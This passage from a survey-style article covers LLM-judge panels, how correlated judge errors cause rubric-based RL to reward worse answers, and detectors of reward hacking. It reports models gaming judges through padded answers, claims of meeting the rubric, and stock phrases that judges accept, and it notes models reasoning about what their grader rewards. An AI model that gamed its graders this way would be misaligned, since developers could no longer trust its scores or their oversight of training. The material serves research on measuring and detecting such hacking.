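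The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

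Disagreement among the judges was a warning sign in these results. The majority was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one judge dissented, compared with 9% (29 of 319) of the items where the judges were unanimous. But an alarm triggered by any dissent would have gone off on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on 430 of those. An alarm that required two dissenters would have gone off on 503 items and missed 67 of the panel's 280 errors.

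Some of the errors are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were among the third of items that people disagreed about most. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

Kohli found similar effective numbers, 2.4 and 2.5, on two other sets of sentence-reasoning questions. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence questions. The comparison between people and judges is rough, because Kohli simulated the groups by drawing labels at random from the human answers to each item.

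### Why pairwise correlations can miss a shared failure

The effective number depends on correlations between pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations among three or more models can't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. The table adapts an example from the proof. Two panels, each with judges A, B and C, mark four equally common outputs as pass or fail.

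| Output | Judges who are wrong in panel 1 | Judges who are wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the outputs, and any two judges are both wrong on a quarter of them. Independent errors would give the same figures, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of judges is three. But all three judges are wrong together on none of the outputs in panel 1 and a quarter of those in panel 2.

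Each panel is unanimous only on output 1, where panel 1 is right and panel 2 is wrong. A developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would therefore always be wrong with panel 2, even though its judges have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations as panel 1's.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two models and became steadily worse as the group grew. The observed rate was 2.5 times the first prediction, but because there were only 17 shared failures, the 90% interval is wide, from 1.7 to 3.4. In a test on programming, all 18 models failed on five of 63 hard problems, about three times the predicted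 rate.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found no such gap. The same kind of statistical model closely predicted how often several of 12 language models would fail together on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. The smaller number of models may explain part of the difference, and so may the multiple-choice format, which lets a model guess correctly without knowing the answer.

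Chen tested the effect of format with 79 graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, the share of questions that every model got wrong was close to zero. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all 18 models failed on the same 10 questions. Five language models marked the written answers by majority vote. Counting an answer as correct if any marker accepted it would reduce the 10 to 3, while requiring all five to accept it would raise the 10 to 19.

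Chen's models were mostly solving problems rather than judging solutions. If they all fail on the same problem but give different wrong answers, comparing the answers will still show disagreement. A developer who wants to know how often a panel approves the same bad output has to measure that rate directly on outputs of known quality. This takes many examples, because even if no shared failure appears in 130 cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

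### When overall agreement hides poor choices

The set of outputs used in an audit can also make a judge look better than it is. In this invented example, a judge scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

| Prompt | Answer | Quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, because the judge gives higher scores to the answers to the easy prompt, which are better. But within each prompt it scores the worse answer higher, so using it for best-of-2 would give worse results than choosing at random.

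*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

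Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in quality and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. These differences raise the overall correlation but can't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

Landesberg asked GPT-5 to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately. On matched pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring answers separately. In a smaller study of five judges, every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and 0.87 overall, and captured 69% of the possible improvement.

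The same problem can affect comparisons between evaluators. Two judges that both give high scores on easy prompts will seem to agree, even if they choose different answers to every prompt. Developers who use a candidate set to monitor best-of-n should therefore measure how much the evaluators disagree about answers to the same prompt.

This also helps explain why panels can look better in some tests than in others. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), an early argument for panels, found that a panel's ranking of chatbots matched a ranking based on human votes better than GPT-4's did. A ranking of chatbots averages judgments over many prompts, so it can be accurate even if the panel often picks the wrong answer to an individual prompt.

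### What makes evaluators differ

Models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes, but the size of the effect varies by leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, sharing a company raised it by only 2 points.

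In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges' errors was only 0.05 higher within a company than across companies. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 for an average panel of seven.

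Accuracy may matter more than origin, because stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

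Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid the trend. A developer who replaces weak judges with stronger ones should therefore expect fewer errors, but all the judges may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

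In Kohli's tests, rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. All nine judges received the same prompt in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if each judge had a different one.

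Varying the prompt can still make a single judge more accurate. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models and found that averaging a model's scores over different prompts generally brought them closer to the reference scores. But averaging can't remove an error that the model makes with every prompt.

None of these audits varied the training data while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much of the overlap the data causes. The clearest experimental evidence for any source of diversity is still Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models with different pretraining seeds make a better ensemble.

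### Judges that resemble the model they are judging

A judge's errors can also overlap with those of the model it scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. Models from the judge's own company often benefited most.

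Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern with written answers. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, from the Qwen family, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). For every judge, models whose mistakes were more like the judge's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They couldn't show that the similarity caused the higher marks, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

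Developers often monitor a model with other models from the same family. These results suggest that a panel of such judges could miss many of the model's mistakes, even if the judges rarely make the same mistakes as one another.

### Correcting for shared causes

If a panel's errors have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers, it might be possible to estimate that cause and remove its effect. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this without using known correct answers. Its method examines how the judges' scores vary together and separates links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It normally assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and the others are biases, then weights the judges by their connection to the quality factor.

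Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On the six rating tasks, its average error was 5% to 33% lower than the plain mean's. On the other six tasks, which required yes-or-no judgements or preferences, a second version of CARE beat all the older methods on five. Its accuracy on summary preferences was 81%, compared with 72% for the best older method, but on Chatbot Arena it was 56%, compared with 55% for the mean.

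CARE can also help researchers decide which biases to look for. When the judges scored peer reviews of research papers, one of the hidden factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

CARE depends on the assumption about quality. If every judge responds more strongly to length than to quality, CARE could treat length as quality and favour the most biased judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful. CARE also did no better than the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's audit.

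Kohli had little success with other corrections. On the main set of sentence pairs, a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised it only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations between errors raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another dataset. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit, but did not test CARE.

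### Outputs that an optimiser has searched for

All these audits use ordinary questions and answers, and an optimiser may find outputs that are very rare among them. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless, but every judge scores it above every good output. An audit of 1,000 outputs would contain about one such output, which would hardly affect the correlations. But a system that draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one would choose a worthless output 63% of the time.

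Zhao and colleagues tested outputs of this kind by showing their judges a correct reference answer together with an answer that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority of the judges accepted the empty answer as correct 44% to 67% of the time, depending on the mark or phrase. CARE reduced this rate to zero for two of the six types, but the rate stayed between 37% and 50% for the other four. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might make this mistake less often.

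Correlations measured on ordinary outputs may therefore understate how much error the judges share once a system optimises against them. They could also overstate it, because Eisenstein and colleagues saw disagreement rise during training, which suggests that errors specific to each judge can grow too. An audit of ordinary outputs can't show whether shared or individual errors will grow faster.

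## Panels of judges used to watch training runs

To see how evaluators' errors change under optimisation, researchers can train a language model with one judge providing the reward and have other judges score its answers at regular intervals. The other judges don't affect the reward, so the model isn't trained to raise their scores.

Several teams used panels of judges to watch training runs in 2026 and found that held-out judges can expose mistakes that only the training judge makes. But all the judges usually follow the same written criteria, so a flaw in those criteria can lead the whole panel to approve of answers that are getting worse.

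### Reinforcement learning on rubrics

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not the quality of medical advice. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

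Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the judge marks the first and last as met, the reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer earns the weight of such a criterion by avoiding the fault.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is easier to inspect than a single overall score because developers can see which criteria an answer met. But it is still a proxy, and it can fail if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important.

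### One training judge and a panel of three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two kinds of failure separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run.

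The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts. It used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference between the panel's grades and the training judge's came from how the judges applied the rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the training judge's errors with an exploitation rate. They took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

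This invented example has ten criteria of equal weight:

| Criteria | Training judge at step 100 | Training judge at step 125 | Panel members accepting at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Met | Met | 3 |
| 4 | Met | Met | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| 7 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| 8 and 9 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| 10 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The training judge has newly credited five criteria (5 to 9), and the whole panel rejects two of them (8 and 9), so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Criterion 4 is left out because the judge had already credited it at step 100. Criterion 7 counts toward the five but not the two, because one panel member accepted it. If criterion 8 had a weight of 3 and the others kept a weight of 1, the rate would be 4/7, or 57%.

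### Results with a weak and a strong judge

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less. In the medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge's marks and the panel's marks rose together.

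By the end of training, most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave was false by the panel's standard. An audit of answers from the untrained model would have given little warning of this. On those answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly accepted only about 10%.

The exploitation rate is a ratio, so it can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. Either way, a high rate means most of the new reward doesn't reflect progress the panel can detect.

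The weak judge caused the same problem in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. A similar measure worked for models that handle both images and text. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a trusted evaluator rejects outputs whose reward rose during training. In several settings, the evaluator rejected these outputs more often than outputs overall, and the paper advises developers to monitor this rejection rate during training.

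Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its listed scores give about 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

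### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort these cases into three kinds:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge accepts an answer that has only some of them.
- **Treating implicit content as explicit (35%).** The judge credits a claim or explanation that the answer never actually gives.
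- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors without changing what they are like, which is a reason to expect some overlap between judges. OpenAI made both judges, though, so other companies' models might show a different pattern.

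Stricter grading instructions can expose some of these errors without a different judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it required. The judge could give such answers high scores. The researchers searched for key phrases to flag these claims, then had a judge regrade the flagged answers, quoting supporting text for each content criterion. They removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

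### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject. They used macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

The panel members matched the experts no better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did. So when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because they count only unanimous rejections, but the rates are a lower bound only if those rejections are nearly always right.

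The panel members also agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria in the training data. Their agreement with experts isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on different answers and in a different way. Experts also disagree with one another about as much as the judges disagree with them. Still, the gap between the panel's internal agreement and its agreement with experts suggests that the three models may share errors, as Kohli's judges did. If so, a low exploitation rate could mean that the training judge is accurate or that it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

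### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses no judge. It compares how the trained model behaves with and without the rubric in its instructions.

The model first sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers with the rubric and without it:

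gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the average per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the model's ordinary answers have become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. If the model instead learns tricks that please a weak judge, the two kinds of answer won't necessarily become more alike.

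Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for much of a run will usually correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak judge, this happened in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising to the end or nearly the end.

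In the medical runs with the weak judge, a developer who stopped when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, depending on model size.

To use the measure, the developer needs access to the model's probabilities and a rubric for every test prompt. The model must also write much better answers when it sees the rubric, and must keep doing so throughout training. Otherwise the gap could close because the answers written with the rubric have become worse.

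Mahmoud and colleagues checked this condition with the panel. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. A developer using the measure on a new model would need to repeat a similar check. The measure also treats the rubric as correct, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

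### The same judges without the rubric

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge. The three panel members judged pairs of answers to 500 prompts with and without the rubric. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

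The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Requiring the judges to be unanimous didn't help. On 255 prompts, the three judges were unanimous both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they chose the trained model on 233 of these, but without it, they chose the untrained model on 195 of those 233 (84%). A developer who watched only the rubric panel would have seen strong agreement and no sign of a problem.

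The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning to see a doctor. Less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became nearly three times as long.

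HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, and judgments made with and without the rubric conflicted less often there than on the main test set. On 33% of the HealthBench prompts that had a clear winner both times, a majority of the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. On the main test set, the figure was 70%. This fits the explanation that the weights caused the problem but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of rubrics differ in other ways too.

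Judges working without the rubric still shared some instructions. Their prompt required them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers.

### Two explanations for the reversal

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reversal with a different training judge. GPT-5.4 compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric. After standard training on medical rubrics, the model won only 3.1% of comparisons, and its answers had grown from about 2,400 characters to 9,200.

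The remedy adds a precision score to the reward. A judge decides whether each sentence of an answer is necessary and factually correct, and precision is the share of sentences that pass. The new reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score, so a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other. With this reward, the model won 68.0% of comparisons and wrote answers of about 3,500 characters. The share of the rubric it covered fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

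However, the remedy rewards much the same qualities that GPT-5.4's instructions emphasised, and the wording of those instructions can greatly affect the results. When Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with another research team's instructions, the win rate of a model trained with one alternative version of the precision reward rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't report the standard reward's result under the new instructions, so the 3.1% figure may also depend partly on the wording.

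*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. If each criterion earns separate credit, a model can make up for missing an urgent diagnosis by adding several pieces of easy advice. For the message "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One of these required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

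In one study, training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped related rubric criteria without changing their wording and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. With this change, the score on the physician-agreed criteria was 34.9. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit for serious faults, raised it to 36.8, still well below the 54.1 the model scored before training.

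So both what a rubric leaves out and how it combines its criteria matter. Limiting answer length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly helped.

The paper also compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric, using two judges from different companies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90% respectively. Removing the rubric can therefore reveal a disagreement that shared criteria were hiding, but a developer would still need a reference, such as expert marks, to decide which judge was right.

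### Watching the gap between two judges

A single held-out judge is a simpler way to monitor training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so they used it only every 20 steps. Both judges marked answers to prompts from benchmarks not included in the training data.

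In the medical run with the largest model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues look at changes in the gap because its size could just mean that one judge tends to give higher scores. If the training judge always scores 20 points too high, or the gold judge always scores 20 points too low, the gap will be 20 points larger at every check, but this constant error won't make it grow.

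This argument applies only when the judge overstates quality by a constant number of points. Suppose a judge marks every met criterion correctly but also accepts 30% of those an answer fails to meet. If true quality falls from 50% to 40%, the judge's score falls from 65% to 58%, and its overstatement grows from 15 to 18 points. A fixed error rate can therefore widen the gap, but it can't make one score rise while the other falls, so movement in opposite directions is stronger evidence of divergence than a growing gap alone.

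A bias that depends on the type of answer could still produce that pattern. If the gold judge marks long answers 10 points too low, and the share of long answers grows from 10% to 90%, its average score will drop by 8 points even if true quality hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and looked for other evidence. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit, so the gold judge's bias probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

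Researchers can avoid the problem by planting a known bias in the training judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to test an agent that identifies when reward hacking starts.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues' method for reducing reward hacking, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all the answers to a prompt in that step on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion should earn nothing whenever that criterion is missing. In effect, the model trains on many smaller candidate objectives without any extra calls to the judge.

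The table shows the average gold score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and model size | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
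| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues trained the medium-sized medical model twice with half the criteria left out, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. That difference is as large as the biggest medical gain in the table, and the lower score is no better than the score from training on the full rubric. The largest science gains are about twice that size, but those settings had only one run each.

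Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's gold score peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria left out, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. A developer who watched the gold judge and kept the best version of the model would therefore have gained much more than one who used dropout and ignored the gold judge.

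Leaving out too many criteria also hurt performance. With about 60% missing, the largest medical model scored 27.7%, slightly below the full-rubric run, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes leaving out individual criteria less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three will be missing only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups. This raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from one of two pairs of runs with the medical model, and in the other pair, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

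Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.

### Use in production training

Much less is public about how developers watch the training of models they release. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have described efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, shows that GPT-4o can detect a stronger model's reward hacking in coding tasks by reading that model's written reasoning. Here a second model checks the first, but it looks for signs of cheating rather than giving another estimate of quality.

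The clearest account of multiple evaluators is in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model. Its developers combined three kinds of reward in general training:

- Fixed rules are precise, but they cover only what a rule can express.
- Outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but are easier to exploit.
- Generative reward models, which are language models that write evaluations, are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

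The developers blended all three so that each would offset the others' weaknesses. This is mitigation rather than detection, because they all affect the reward. The report's description of this system doesn't mention a judge kept out of training.

Held-out judges may become less independent as models learn more about how developers grade them. OpenAI reports that, during training, several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what their grader rewards, without special prompting. A model that learns what one judge rewards may score poorly with a different one, but if it learns what language-model judges reward in general, it could also score highly with a panel that had no part in its training.

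## Tests of detectors against known cases of reward hacking

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has to clean four patches of dirt from a 25-square grid. It can carry each patch to a bin, which takes several moves, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor reading that counts the squares without visible dirt, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

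Osei wrote one policy that always covers the dirt and another that always delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The first averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the second averaged 23.9 and 3.6, so nobody could tell from the proxy which policy was cheating. A neural network trained on the proxy alone also learned to cheat, finishing with a proxy score of 23 and delivering nothing.

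Detection is easy here because Osei knows both ways to cheat. The robot can cover dirt, or it can pick up a patch and never deliver it. The number of times it does either exactly equals its gain in proxy score minus its true reward. Osei trained a second network with a penalty for both and some demonstrations of honest cleaning. It also finished with a proxy score of 23, but it covered nothing, delivered two patches, and was still carrying a third when time ran out.

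Developers rarely have a complete list of possible cheats. Researchers measure how well a detector works without such a list by testing it on cases where they know whether hacking occurred but withhold the answer from the detector.

### Recall, precision, false alarms and delay

A detector usually gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold. Researchers describe its performance with several measures:

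- **Recall** is the share of hacks that set off an alarm.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of honest cases that set off an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct.
- **Delay** is the time between the start of hacking and the alarm, often in training steps.

Precision depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 5% of 1,000 outputs are hacks, and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 45 of the 50 hacks and 95 of the 950 legitimate outputs, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, about a third, are correct. If half the outputs were hacks, the same detector would flag 450 hacks and 50 legitimate outputs, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore have high precision on a test set with many hacks and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

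Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in recall at the threshold a developer would use. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a simple statistical classifier and a language-model judge both had AUROCs of about 95% on records of AI agents' work. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier's recall was 83% and the judge's was 71%.

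The two tests used different sets of honest cases, and this choice can greatly affect the results. Some agents had been told to hack but refused. The judge gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary runs. The researchers left the refusals out of the judge's test because the high scores correctly reflected the suspicious context. But a developer who wants an alarm only when an agent hacks would count those scores as false alarms.

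*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines examples from several sources, shows how much language-model detectors vary. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 96.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, while GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 81.7% and a false-alarm rate of 35.3%. If 5% of cases were hacks, at most 13% of GPT-5 Nano's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every hack. *RH-Detect* also warns that pooling the sources can inflate a detector's score, because the detector may only be separating obvious hacks in one source from obviously honest cases in another.

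In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model did much worse at identifying hacks from the task description, the agent's visible actions and the recorded outcome. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The model had no record of events on the host computer or of how the reward was produced. Giving a detector better evidence may therefore help more than replacing it with a stronger model.

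### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of detectors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments and trained agents of different capability on them, varying network size, training time, how finely the agents could control their actions, and how noisy their observations were.

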